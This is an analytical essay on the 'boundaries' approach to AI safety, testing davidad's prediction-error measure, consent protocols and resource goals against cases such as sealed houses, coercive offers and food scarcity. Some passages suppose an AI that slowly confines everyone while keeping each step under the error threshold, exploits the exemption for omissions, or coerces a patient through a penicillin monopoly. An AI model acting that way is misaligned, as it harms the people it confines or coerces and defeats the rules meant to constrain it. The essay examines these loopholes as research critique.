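Davidad gives no formula for prediction error. A common choice is the logarithmic score, which charges a model log₂(1/q) bits when something happens to which it had given probability q. Suppose that the freer model always has the true probabilities. If a person's true chance of leaving home on a given day is p, and the separated model gives q, the expected excess error for that day is

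Excess = p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q))

where a term that begins with zero counts as zero.

Suppose the separated model describes a typical person, who has a 0.9 chance of leaving home. While Ann is free to leave, p and q are both 0.9, so the excess error is zero. Then a builder seals her house, and p falls to 0. The model gave her only a 0.1 chance of staying in, so the excess error rises to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits.

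Carl has been locked in his house for years. Under the same model, his excess error is already 3.3 bits a day, and it doesn't change if the builder adds a second wall. These results match both of davidad's verdicts.

But an engineer could instead fit the separated model to Carl's own history, and it would then predict him much better. Suppose it gives him a 0.01 chance of leaving. If someone then unlocks the door and his true chance rises to 0.9, the excess error is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99), or about 5.5 bits. By this measure, releasing Carl is a larger crossing than imprisoning Ann.

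| Act | Change in excess error, model of a typical person | Change in excess error, model of the person's own past |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing Ann's house | +3.3 bits | +3.3 bits |
| Adding a second wall to Carl's | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocking Carl's door | −3.3 bits | +5.5 bits |

Davidad's definition requires a model that represents the boundary, and both models do. But it does not specify whose behaviour an engineer should fit the model to, and whether Carl's release is a repair or a crossing depends on that choice of reference class.

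The choice matters so much because Ann's 3.3 bits need not include any infiltration, the leakage that Critch measures in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. If engineers fit both models as well as possible to the histories they are testing, the excess error in predicting a person's next inner state and action equals Critch's infiltration. Sealing the house adds little infiltration, because Ann sees the concrete and feels it when she pushes, so it affects her thoughts and movements through her senses. Davidad reaches a different verdict by holding the separated model fixed and including in it an ability to reach the nearby streets. The excess error then also includes misfit, the difference between how the fixed model describes people and how this person now lives.

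Critch's measure can miss a sedative that a jailer gives every prisoner every day. Davidad's test can detect the drug because a model of typical people would fit the drugged prisoners badly. But someone must first decide what is typical and which abilities belong in the model. Davidad includes the ability to walk down the street, yet he thinks destroying a person's food supplies is almost surely not a crossing, even though typical people can also get food.

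The verdict on the second wall also depends on the inaction baseline, in which Carl stays locked in. If his captor plans to release him on Friday, a wall the builder adds on Thursday makes no difference that day but adds 3.3 bits every day from Friday on.

The test has more trouble when two builders act at once. Suppose each pours enough concrete to seal Ann's house. If the first had done nothing, the second builder's concrete would have kept her in anyway, so the first adds no error, and the same is true of the second. By this test, neither builder has crossed Ann's boundary, even though she is trapped. The Shapley value, which Critch had suggested for dividing control between the inside and the outside of a system, could also divide the error here, and would assign each builder about 1.7 bits. But it would assign the same amount to whoever built Carl's second wall, if the first wall counts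 as a contribution and not as background. In Davidad's verdict, the first wall is background. That may be reasonable for a wall that has stood for years, but somebody has to decide when a wrong is old enough to count as background.

### Which people are typical

In his answers, davidad favours a model of people in general over a model of one person. Besides typical positions, he mentions typical human interactions and how much control people typically have over whether to accept something. This rules out a model fitted only to Carl, but it leaves open whether the typical person is a typical human, a typical citizen of Carl's country or a typical person in Carl's circumstances.

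A very broad class gives weaker protection to people who live unusual lives. Dora is bedridden and leaves her house on one day in twenty. A model that gives her a 0.9 chance of leaving already has an excess error of 2.9 bits a day, so sealing her house adds only 0.4 bits, less than a seventh of what it adds for Ann. A narrower class makes this worse. A model of bedridden people that correctly gives her a 0.05 chance has no excess error before the sealing, which then adds 0.07 bits. Yet Dora may lose as much as Ann, because she might need to get out in a fire.

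An engineer could instead model what happens when Dora tries to leave. This would help because concrete makes every attempt fail. But average error weights each situation by how often it arises, so losing a freedom she seldom uses would still add little to the average. The engineer could correct for this by giving extra weight to attempts to leave a burning house, but would then be deciding which freedoms matter.

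A prison officer and a kidnapper may lock identical doors on two men who would otherwise walk out. If the reference class is all adults, both commit a crossing of the same size. If the officer's prisoner is instead classed with convicted prisoners, his confinement is typical and the officer adds almost no prediction error. But confinement is also typical of kidnap victims, so classing the other man with them would excuse the kidnapper too. Most people would accept the class of convicts but not the class of victims, because they think a court may imprison a burglar but a kidnapper may not imprison anybody. The frequencies do not distinguish the two classes, so a designer who wants the AI to treat the two cases differently needs a theory of entitlement, at least a small one about who may lock up whom.

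The designer could also choose not to distinguish the officer from the kidnapper, since an AI that never locked anyone in would not need to know about courts. But davidad's night watchman would still have to decide whether to stop the officer, the kidnapper or both.

### Typical as an empirical standard

A defender of the test can reply that "typical human" is an empirical standard, not a moral one. A statistician can measure how often people leave their homes without taking a view on whether they have a right to. For many abilities, the choice of class also makes little difference. People in almost every country and period have left their homes, so a designer who chose the whole species would agree about Ann with one who chose a single city.

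This reply also gives a good answer to a puzzle that a commenter raised under Lakin's post. Cells let in many viruses, just as they let in nutrients, and the commenter could not see how to distinguish the two cases without appealing to the cell's preferences. On davidad's test, the difference is statistical and does not depend on those preferences. A model of a typical cell predicts what a cell does after it absorbs sugar, but not what it does after a virus takes over its machinery.

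The answer works because most cells are healthy. If nearly every cell in a culture carried the virus, a model fitted to that culture would describe infected cells, and curing one would increase the model's prediction error. The same problem arises with people whenever their typical condition is itself a wrong.

Suppose a regime confines women to their homes, so that a typical woman leaves on one day in ten. Under a model fitted to these women, sealing one of them in completely adds 0.15 bits of prediction error, while enabling her to leave on nine days in ten adds 2.5 bits. An AI that tolerated an increase of up to half a bit could therefore seal her in, but it could not enable her to leave that often.

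Fitting the model to women everywhere reverses the second verdict, since releasing her now removes 2.5 bits. A designer might prefer the worldwide class for a moral reason, because the regime's treatment of women is unjust. But a larger class also supplies more data, and no single government can change it. A designer could adopt "all of humanity" on those grounds without taking a view about the rights of women, and the rule would happen to favour them.

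A broader class does not help when nearly everyone suffers the same deprivation, and a powerful AI could bring that about. Suppose it lowers everyone's chance of leaving home by 0.1 each year, from 0.9 to zero, and engineers refit the model each year to current behavior. No single year adds more than 0.15 bits of prediction error. The nine steps add about half a bit in total, whereas making the same change all at once would add 3.3 bits. By the end, the AI has confined everyone to their homes, and the model predicts that a typical person stays there.

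Engineers can prevent this by freezing the model before the AI starts to act, but they would then have to choose the date. A child's death from infectious disease would be fairly ordinary under a model frozen in the eighteenth century, but not under one frozen today. A frozen model also grows less accurate as people change their lives for reasons of their own. Davidad concedes part of the problem when he calls the existing patterns in advertising "already pretty bad". An AI that stays within bad existing patterns can do as much harm as people already do.

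One repair is to fit the model only to people nobody is interfering with. This would remove the confined women and Carl from the data. But the engineer would need to know what counts as interference before fitting the model, and the model was supposed to help find that out. The engineer can avoid this circularity, as Rothbard did, by saying independently what people are entitled to, but the standard of normal life would then be a moral baseline.

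Another reply in the thread takes roughly that course. Its author says the verdict on the concrete house depends on how far out the membrane extends, and in particular on how much of the law it includes. The author no longer wants to treat piercing as necessarily objective. In most everyday cases, on this view, people who find others distracting should become harder to distract, but society agrees to blame someone who blows an airhorn in another person's ear. This view relies on a convention about who should have to deal with noise, where davidad relies on typicality. The convention easily handles the kidnapper and the prison officer, but it makes the boundary depend on whatever the law happens to be.

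The choice of reference class hardly matters for preventing human extinction. In every plausible class, including prisoners, bedridden people and the women under the regime, almost everyone alive today will be alive tomorrow, so killing a person produces a very large prediction error. The empirical standard therefore works best for the purpose davidad had most in mind, and becomes less reliable as the rule covers more of how people live.

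His ambitions went beyond survival. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he describes his ultimate goal as formal injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. Prediction error is an uncertain guide to harm, because it measures abnormality whether it is beneficial or harmful. Under a model of a typical human, a treatment that let people live to 200 would produce at least as much prediction error as many injuries do.

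Some harms also leave prediction error unchanged. A commenter under Lakin's post imagines someone who wants to hurt a man called Steve and knows him well. This person creates minds that Steve would care about, makes them suffer and never tells him. Nothing that Steve does or experiences changes, so the separated model stays as accurate as before. The commenter thinks that designers could patch this case, but that a clever AI intent on hurting Steve would find others that no human had thought of. The test finds no crossing here, whichever baseline the designer chooses, and many people would call that result wrong. This limit on what boundaries can protect is separate from the baseline problem.

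### The exemption for omissions

In one of the seven cases, someone has a cure but does not share it with a dying person. Davidad answers that this is definitely not a crossing, because "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact".

This follows from the inaction baseline. If a₀ is doing nothing, and the agent does nothing, then Excess(a) equals Excess(a₀) and the difference is zero, whatever happens to the patient. The result would be the same for a stranger with a spare dose and for a doctor who had promised to treat her. A moral baseline would distinguish them by comparing the doctor's conduct with the treatment he owed.

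Safety is a good reason for the exemption. An AI that obeys such a rule always has at least one permitted option, doing nothing. If omissions counted, the AI would commit a crossing whenever anyone caught a disease it could have prevented, and it might have to supervise everybody's life to avoid committing crossings. People who fear a domineering AI have reason to want the exemption even if they think a human who withheld the cure would be acting very badly.

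Another commenter asked whether davidad was sure of his answer even when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. The rule can be read in two ways. If it applies only to the AI's acts, as in the prediction-error test, withholding a vaccine is never a crossing. If it applies to the whole course of events, a lethal virus entering someone's body counts against the AI's plan, whoever released it. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis fits the second reading, since it concerns features of possible histories that should stay near zero. So does the claim, quoted in Lakin's compilation, that davidad's plan could protect people from pandemics, because stopping a pandemic requires an AI to act.

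A designer can combine the two readings by giving the AI protective tasks and forbidding it to commit crossings while carrying them out. Davidad accepts that the prohibitions need a few positive goals alongside them. The designer then has to choose those goals, and can't use the prediction-error test to do so, because every failure to protect someone scores zero on it.

What counts as doing nothing is as uncertain here as it was with the brother's standing order. Suppose an AI controls the lock on Ann's front door. If the door stays unlocked until the AI sends a signal to lock it, sending the signal is an act and scores 3.3 bits. If the door locks itself every night and opens only when the AI sends a signal in the morning, not sending the signal is an omission and scores zero. Ann is equally trapped in both cases, and the scores differ only because of how the lock is wired.

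A designer might avoid this by comparing the AI's conduct with a world where nobody had built it. Ann would then have an ordinary door, so leaving her locked in would count as a crossing however the lock worked. This baseline also improves the verdict on the AI that takes over the economy and then stops maintaining the machines, because without that AI people would have kept the ability to support themselves. It still permits the AI to withhold a cure it invented, since without the AI the cure would not exist.

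But the same baseline would let the AI kill a patient whom it cured of a fatal infection last year. Without the AI she would be dead today, so killing her now would leave her condition no further from the typical than it would have been in the world without the AI, and would not count as a crossing under the test. A baseline that starts today forbids the killing but allows the AI to leave Ann locked in. Designers of impact measures have met similar difficulties with inaction baselines. The designer of a boundary rule could use both baselines and forbid any act that counts as a crossing under either. This would rule out both killing the patient and leaving Ann locked in, although the AI could still withhold the cure it invented.

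Even this combined rule misses some omissions that are wrong because of who owns something. For example, an AI running a pharmacy might hold insulin that a patient has already paid for and do nothing when she comes to collect it. The outcome is the same as if the AI had been inactive from today. If the patient would have found no other supplier in a world without the AI, she is no worse off than in that world either. A human pharmacist who kept the insulin would be stealing it, but the AI can recognise this as theft only if its designer has told it that the insulin belongs to the patient.

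## Consent: who may open a boundary, and against what alternative

A surgeon who removes a tumour and a mugger who stabs a stranger both push a blade through someone's skin. The prediction-error test counts both as crossings, because neither blade acts through the senses. Most people judge the two very differently, because the patient agreed to the operation.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Davidad uses the example of a surgeon to explain what his own version of boundaries lacks. An AI that stopped every blade from cutting someone's skin would stop the surgeon too, and the patient could do nothing about it. Davidad hopes to solve this with what Critch calls "boundary protocols". As Lakin summarises the idea, an AI would find the right protocol and follow it, and all its cooperation with other agents would then be safe. Davidad wrote in February 2024 that this vision, if it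 worked out, would be strictly superior to his own, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics and hoped Critch could.

### Crossings that follow a decision rule

Critch illustrates the idea informally in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* with two paramecia (single-celled organisms) named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

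Infiltration alone cannot distinguish a boundary that a system opens from one that is forced. Suppose Alex carries one of two equally likely variants of a gene, and Bailey cannot perceive which. The gene adds one bit of infiltration when it enters Bailey, whether Bailey opens for an exchange or Alex punctures Bailey and injects it. But Bailey's own rule could be used to predict, a moment earlier, that Bailey would open for the exchange and stay closed to the injection. A formal protocol could therefore excuse any infiltration that enters where the system's own rule has opened the boundary.

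Such a protocol would need several additions to cover surgery. The patient decides hours before the surgeon cuts, and by then an anaesthetic has suspended the rule that produced her decision. The protocol has to let her earlier decision stand and specify how long she can withdraw it. It also has to record what she agreed to, because permission to remove a tumour does not allow the surgeon to take a kidney through the same incision.

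A commenter on davidad's dialogue asked whether euthanasia is always a boundary violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. It seems to be one under Critch's condition that the decision rule "continue operating", no matter how often the patient has asked for it, because no decision rule is left afterwards. Dropping the condition would permit euthanasia, but it would also excuse someone who persuades a person to open her boundary and then destroys her ability to decide anything.

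A virus does roughly this to a cell. Under Lakin's post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the commenter who asked how a virus differs from a nutrient noted that cells let some viruses in, "albeit against their better judgement". Critch's decision rule includes no such judgement, so admitting a virus is as much the cell's decision as admitting sugar, and the virus enters without a violation. The violation comes later, when the viral genes take over the cell's machinery and the cell's old rule stops operating.

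This is a reasonable answer for cells, but it does not help when an intruder leaves the decision rule intact. Suppose a man in a gas company's uniform rings Ann's bell. She lets him in to read the meter, and he photographs her letters and leaves. Ann's rule is to admit people in that uniform. His visit does not impair that rule, so by Critch's condition he has not violated her boundary.

A designer could ask instead whether Ann would have opened the door if she had known who he was. As it stands, this test is too strict. A customer might not have bought a sofa if she had known the shop next door sold it for less, but few people would say the seller violated a boundary by not telling her. To treat the two cases differently, the designer needs a view about what people are entitled to know before they agree to something.

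### The tenant and the landlord

Later in his sequence, Critch describes an electrician who comes to repair the wiring in someone's home. By default, the householder is the boundary between her home and the electrician, who may come in only if she agrees. Once she has let him in, the repairs become the boundary between him and the rest of her life. Her consent covers only the agreed job, so he may replace a switch, but he may not sneak back to unplug her heater or use her broken thermostat to send emails from her account.

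Critch adds that the landlord may admit the electrician instead, if the tenancy agreement allows it. Suppose the tenant refuses to let the electrician in and the landlord agrees to, each using a decision rule that is working normally. Someone who knew every physical influence on the flat, but not what the agreement meant, could not tell whether the electrician was trespassing. An exception for consent therefore fails the "whose" half of the test for inheritance until the designer adds tenancy law, or some other account of who controls the flat.

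Consent to crossing a body's boundary raises fewer disputes, since most people accept that a competent adult decides about her own operation. But a doctor who vaccinates a screaming toddler follows the parents' decision and overrides the child's. A designer who wants to allow this has to specify who decides for a child, and until what age. That is a moral judgement, but a small one, like choosing which beings to protect.

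The designer could leave such questions to the law. A commenter on davidad's dialogue thought that people have to choose among several possible boundaries for property and the sovereignty of communities, and that culture, custom and local law already constrain the choice. AI systems built to match the boundaries the law now protects would be easier to deploy. Following the law settles the landlord's case, but unjust laws would then also decide whose consent counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint about laws that gave a husband everything his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him. An AI that followed those laws would have asked the husband, not the wife, for permission to spend her wages.

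A sceptical commenter on Lakin's post worried that the theory would reduce to a theory of consent. If the membrane is narrow, it is easy to think of ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it. If it is wide enough to prevent all of them, other people will have to pierce it constantly. Whether a crossing is acceptable then depends entirely on whether the person has implicitly agreed to it, and the membrane adds nothing. Another commenter replied that the sceptic had asserted this about every possible membrane without proving it. A boundary around the body does add something, because it identifies cutting and injecting as acts that need consent and walking past as one that does not. A boundary around a flat adds less, because the tenant and the landlord already agree that the electrician needs somebody's permission.

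### The slave owner's proposal

Even when everyone agrees whose consent counts, someone can obtain it in the wrong way. A robber says, "Your money or your life", and his victim hears him, considers her options and hands over her purse. He has influenced her only through her senses, and her decision rule has kept operating. Zimmerman (1981) observes in *Coercive Wage Offers* that victims of coercion do what they most want under the circumstances. By Critch's condition, she has opened her own boundary.

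The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a drug company could make the same proposal to a dying patient. The robber's victim and the patient would both die if they refused, so measuring the pressure on each of them would not distinguish the robbery from the sale. But the robber would make his victim worse off for refusing, while the company would leave the patient as she was. The robber's proposal is therefore a threat and the company's is an offer, and telling them apart requires a baseline for judging whether someone is made worse off.

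Robert Nozick introduced the term "baseline" for this comparison in his essay "Coercion" (1969). Kiener's *Coercion* quotes the essay's best-known example. An owner usually beats his slave each morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now performs a certain task.

Suppose the slave rates an ordinary day without a beating at 0, the task at −3 and a beating at −10. If he refuses, he gets −10. In the normal course of events he would also get −10, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the proposal is an offer. In the morally expected course of events nobody beats him, so refusing leaves him 10 worse off and the proposal is a threat. In either case, he does 7 better by complying than by refusing.

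Nozick did not think the moral baseline should always prevail. In another of his examples, which Zimmerman reports, a drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day also demands a disagreeable task. This is a threat compared with the normal course of events, but an offer compared with the moral course if the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all. Zimmerman adds the case of a factory owner who kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. The table compares the outcome of each person's refusal with three baselines, assuming that the kidnapper ought to take his victim home.

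| Proposal | Normal course | Proposer does nothing | Moral course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber: money or life | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner: task or beating | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Drug supplier: extra task or no dose | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| Kidnapper: bad job or starvation | Offer | Offer | Threat |

When the normal and moral courses differ, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral course and the addict the normal one, so both face threats. Since people usually prefer the course that is better for them, the rule in effect counts a proposal as a threat if it is one measured against either baseline. The rule gives plausible results in all four cases, but a designer using it still has to work out the moral baseline. It also relies on the recipient's preferences, which Critch hoped to make less fundamental than boundaries.

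The philosopher Michael Gorr objected that if preferences matter when the two baselines diverge, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines coincide. But letting preferences decide every case would go too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so on that rule an employer who proposed to dismiss a shirker would count as coercing him.

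Alan Wertheimer's influential book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline throughout. On his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. For the threat to coerce her, she must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener illustrates this condition by noting that a person may be entitled to damage a car if her arm is threatened, but not to kill someone if her flowers are. Wertheimer's account explains why the slave's agreement does not bind him, but an AI could apply the account only if it already knew what everyone ought to have.

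Zimmerman rejects moral baselines because he thinks coercion is wrong for undermining freedom, not for violating some earlier obligation. If coercion meant the violation of rights, he argues, the old dispute over whether capitalists coerce workers would be "wholly parasitic on the prior moral question" of whether capitalism is just. Zwolinski makes almost the same complaint about the non-aggression principle and property.

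Zimmerman therefore keeps the normal course as his baseline and accepts that the slave owner makes a genuine offer. He calls the offer coercive because the slave would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point that the owner actively prevents him from reaching. The kidnapper coerces the man on the island for the same reason. A second factory owner, who merely finds the man there and offers him equally bad work, exploits him without coercing him.

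An account based on prevention suits a boundary rule better than one based on rights, because prevention is causal and an AI might be able to measure it. But Zimmerman reports two cases from a journal editor that test this advantage. In one, a man steals a car from someone who needs it to earn a living, then offers to return it if the victim does a disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it, and its owner takes it back and makes the same offer. The causal facts about who prevents whom from driving are the same in both cases. Zimmerman is unsure whether the owner's offer is coercive, and says that some intuitions may have to yield to the theory. A designer who agrees with him will treat Ann's recovery of her coins from Ben's safe like Ben's original theft.

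A defender of boundaries can avoid much of this dispute when the threat concerns a body. A beating is itself a violation, so the designer can forbid an AI from obtaining consent by threatening one. The rule seems circular, because it defines a violation by the absence of valid consent, and invalid consent by the threat of a violation. This is harmless here because the slave has not agreed to the beating at all, so the beating is a violation whether or not the slave's consent to the task is valid. The rule covers both the robber and the slave owner without a theory of property.

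It does not cover proposals to withhold something. Zimmerman imagines a man who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then offers some to an infected person at an outrageous price. Suppose an AI does the same, but asks the patient to accept a brain implant instead of paying money. The AI bought the penicillin from willing sellers, and if she refuses, it does nothing. It has neither crossed her boundary nor threatened to. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing from today on, the proposal is an offer.

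Zimmerman is inclined to call the monopolist's offer coercive because the monopolist prevented the patient from buying penicillin on better terms. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock, Zimmerman would call the same price exploitative but not coercive. A designer who adopted this prevention condition could therefore protect the patient without a theory of fair prices. But a farmer who fences his field also prevents other people from growing food there. If one of them is hungry enough to work for him at bad wages, his job offer seems coercive under the same condition. Some socialists would welcome that result. A designer who wants to void the AI's bargain but uphold the farmer's has to explain why the farmer may keep others off the field, which again requires an entitlement theory.

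### Bad trades and advertisements

The reader who had asked Davidad about distraction and concrete also raised a version of this problem about trade. Suppose a seller offers a buyer a bad trade, knowing that she will accept it because of an advertisement she has just seen. Davidad answered that this is "definitely not" a violation, because the seller has not corrupted the tendency he exploits. The baseline in this answer is the buyer as the seller finds her, already influenced by the advertisement.

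If the seller also shows her the advertisement, davidad's answer is "maybe". An influence that resembles typical human interactions uses a normal channel and is not a violation, but an unprecedented superstimulus (something far more compelling than people ordinarily encounter) would be.

These verdicts would let one AI system show the buyer an unprecedented superstimulus and another then sell her something worthless. Only the advertiser would have committed a violation, and the seller's bargain would stand. If the same company ran both systems, a designer could prevent this by treating them as one agent. That would not help if the seller noticed how an unrelated system's advertisement had affected her.

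Davidad calls persuasion a weak point of the boundaries concept and says the concept needs additional criteria for avoiding psychological harm. One of the two patches he suggests is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would examine each action such a system proposed, and the system could not take any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This patch has the advantage of needing no baseline for fair persuasion, since it excludes threats, offers and advertisements.

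A ban on communicating with humans would stop the AI from asking for consent. An AI surgeon could not tell a patient what the operation involved or ask whether she wanted it. A human doctor could ask her instead, but the AI would break the ban if it told the doctor the risks. If it didn't, the patient would have to decide without whatever the AI knew.

The other patch is a criterion for deception, which davidad credits to the writer Mariven. To apply it, an AI must model human mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad concedes is not fully accurate as science. The criterion might cover the man in the gas company's uniform, but it would not obviously cover the robber, who may mean exactly what he says, or an AI that honestly states its terms for penicillin. Davidad wanted more work on the problem and more varied proposals.

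A commenter replied that advertisers have a direct incentive to violate boundaries, and wanted membranes to help protect people from anyone who does so, as well as to restrain the AI itself. An AI with that task could not keep silent whenever it was unsure whether a message was fair. It might have to decide whether to block a casino's advertisement but let through a charity's appeal, even though both are truthful and resemble messages people see every day.

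## Food, air and property: resources outside the body

An AI system could kill people by taking the resources they need to survive, without interfering with anyone's body or obtaining consent unfairly. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Protecting agent boundaries*, Lakin's January 2024 essay. The reader wrote that if someone takes all the food from the local supermarkets, the people who shop there will starve, although nobody has done anything to their boundaries, and that blocking out the sun could wipe out humanity in the same way. Lakin replied that emptying the shops does not violate the shoppers' boundaries, though it probably violates the farmer's, and that blocking the sun could be a violation.

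The essay treats a violation as a collision. A sword pierces a cat if there is a sword, the two meet, and the cat is too weak to resist or too slow to dodge. People can therefore protect cats by removing swords, keeping swords and cats apart, or making cats tougher. None of these measures helps a shopper who starves because her food did not arrive, since nothing has collided with her.

Davidad also thinks that destroying someone's food sources is almost surely not a crossing, but an engineer could get the opposite answer from his prediction-error test. Suppose the separated model gives a typical person a 0.999 chance of eating each day. If the shops are empty and her true chance falls to zero, the excess error rises by log₂(1/0.001), or about 10 bits. That is three times what the concrete added when the builder sealed Ann's house. Davidad's verdict requires a model that leaves out the ability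 to obtain food. One reason to leave it out is that the test would otherwise count anyone who bought the last loaf in town as crossing the boundaries of everyone behind them in the queue.

Blocking the sun is partly an easier case. Extreme cold acts directly on the body, as the explosion beside the woman's ear did, and would soon fall outside the conditions in which the separated model works. But people with working heaters would still starve when the crops failed, which raises the same problem as the empty supermarkets.

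### Water, sustenance and a habitable atmosphere

Davidad's remedy is to keep the boundary where it is and add separate goals for resources outside it. Commenting on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he wrote that an AI safety agenda would also have to specify "a handful of constructive goals", such as providing clean water and sustenance and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agreed with Lakin that the list would probably include clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata". His 2022 night watchman proposal already included a similar goal, as a term for natural resources.

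A designer who adopts such a goal has to decide how much to provide. Physiology can set the level for bare survival. Without taking any view about justice, a doctor can work out how much water, energy and oxygen a person needs to stay alive. Above that level, physiology gives less guidance. "Sustenance" might mean enough porridge to prevent starvation or a diet on which children grow to their full height, and "hospitable" air might be air in which nobody suffocates or air that does not shorten the life of someone with asthma. A more generous level protects more people but takes more resources.

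Deciding who must provide the food is harder. Suppose three villagers each need four sacks of grain to survive the winter. One, a farmer, has twelve sacks, and his two neighbours have none. An AI with the goal of providing sustenance can save everyone by moving eight sacks to the neighbours. In case the farmer objects, the designer must decide beforehand whether the neighbours' need overrides the farmer's claim to the grain.

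If the farmer has only eight sacks, the AI can keep two people alive but not three. It could leave the farmer his four sacks and have the other two villagers draw lots for the rest, or it could leave him all eight. An AI that scored itself by its worst-off citizen, as davidad's night watchman did, would give each villager two and two-thirds sacks. If four sacks is the minimum, all three would die. An AI that counted survivors instead of shortfalls would avoid this, but it would need a way to choose the survivors.

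A defender can answer that these conflicts come from scarcity, which a capable AI might end. If it could produce food cheaply enough to feed everyone, it would not need to take the farmer's grain. This is a good reply for a world that has reached abundance, but to get there the AI needs land, energy and machinery that other people hold. The AI may also belong to a company that says it owes nobody free food. A designer who tells the AI to feed people anyway has given them a claim on the company's property.

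An AI with constructive goals can no longer comply by doing nothing. If it must supply the whole world with clean water, it has to act constantly and on a large scale, and it needs the power to do so. Designers could leave such tasks to human institutions and give the AI only prohibitions, but people would then be only as safe from starvation as those institutions made them.

A commenter under Lakin's post imagined a billion AI systems that each add a small amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere and together make the planet uninhabitable. Suppose the air stays safe up to 1,000 tonnes of the gas, and each system emits two grams. The total is 2,000 tonnes, although no single system makes a measurable difference. This problem arises even though the atmosphere seems to be a simpler case, because everyone needs roughly the same air and hardly anyone claims to own it.

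A limit of one gram per system would prevent the disaster, but a company could claim a larger share by running more copies. Shares based on past emissions would use a status-quo baseline and reward whoever polluted first. Equal shares for every human being would require AI systems to buy their allowances from people. All three schemes keep the air equally breathable but give the right to use it to different parties. A designer who cares only about survival can choose any of them, so the missing entitlement matters less here than it does for grain.

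### A loaf inside two membranes

Another way to handle starvation is to widen the boundary to include what a person needs. One commenter under Lakin's post observed that isolating someone or killing their family harms them without piercing their membrane, and suggested that a person's membrane might have dimensions that extend over what they care about and what affects their survival.

The sceptic who feared that the theory would reduce to one of consent had already objected to this move, suspecting that similar agents could not all have membranes wide enough to keep them safe. The sceptic's example was a person who declares that their membrane is their entire US state. If a woman in Ohio claims all of Ohio as her membrane, her neighbours pierce it by living there, and if they make the same claim, she pierces theirs.

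Food produces this conflict on a much smaller scale. Suppose Ann and Dora depend on the same shop, and each has its bread inside her membrane. If one loaf is left, whichever of them eats it crosses the other's boundary. With a hundred customers, every purchase crosses ninety-nine boundaries. The shop could still sell bread if the customers had tacitly agreed that whoever pays the shopkeeper may take the loaf. But then whether a purchase is a violation depends on that agreement, which has the same content as the ordinary law of sale.

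Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter conjectured that a weaker version of the sceptic's claim could be proved by a counting argument, which reasons from the proportion of possible cases that have some feature. If a designer picked a property of the membrane at random and protected it without considering what is inside, the commenter expected that the property would almost certainly be either too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the inside or so strict that protecting it would itself do damage. "Damage" here means movement towards states that the being inside would not want, so the conjecture relies on the preferences that Critch hoped to do without. No designer proposes to choose at random, however, and a carefully chosen property might succeed even if nearly all random ones fail. The commenter concluded only that designers need a better method than this random choice.

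A membrane of intermediate size may sometimes work, as with air. Everyone in a room depends on the same air, so their extended membranes overlap almost completely, but one person's breathing leaves plenty for the rest. Overlap causes conflict only when one person's use leaves less for another. A designer could therefore extend everyone's boundary to include breathable air and the sunlight that reaches the Earth as a whole. Someone who blocked out the sun would then violate everybody's boundary, and people could object without owning the sunlight. People do compete for light locally, as when one neighbour's tree shades another's vegetables, but a rule that allows for degrees could ignore such minor losses.

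This reasoning supports Lakin's suspicion that blocking the sun could be a violation. It does not apply to the supermarket case, because food that one person eats is no longer available to anyone else.

### The farmer's grain

Law and custom usually settle who may eat a loaf by deciding who owns it. Lakin suggests that it may be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property rights. One reply to Lakin's post was that if membranes include property rights, the rule could cover the destruction of someone's food sources. The reader who had raised the case of hunger partly agreed, but pointed out that a farmer owns his food sources.

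The farmer's property rights do give his customers some protection, because an AI that respects them cannot starve the customers by stealing or burning his crops. But the customers are safe only as long as farmers want to keep selling them food. Suppose an AI company offers every farmer in a region twice what his land earns under wheat, they all accept, and the company builds data centres on the land. The price of bread rises until the poorest people in the region cannot afford it. The company has violated nobody's property rights, and nobody has broken a contract. The commenter who imagined the toxic gas also mentioned an AI that makes food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its actions.

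Whether this company wronged the poor depends on the baseline. They are worse off than they were last year, and worse off than if the company had done nothing. But under a moral baseline drawn from ordinary property law, they have lost nothing they were due, because no one owed them bread at the old price. A designer who extends the membrane to property adopts this moral baseline for everything outside the body. Someone who thinks the company did wrong will want people to have a claim to food even when they don't own it, which takes the designer back to constructive goals.

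Even where property protects people, the AI has to know who owns what. Lakin compares the protection of agents to computer security, in which cryptography can ensure that only the processes that need to read or write a piece of memory hold the keys to it. The cryptography can be nearly perfect, but an engineer first has to decide which process needs which memory. A designer who protects farmland would likewise need a register of owners, since measurement alone would protect whoever held the land, just as it protected Ben's hold on the stolen coins.

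The registers differ from place to place. Miyazono, who wrote the comment about law and custom under davidad's dialogue, noted there that such boundaries "vary wildly". He also guessed that boundaries which emerge without any such choice may be enough for every use related to preserving life. That is plausible for skin and lungs, but food is a harder case. It is necessary for life and is also property, so an AI trying to keep people alive cannot avoid the boundaries that vary.

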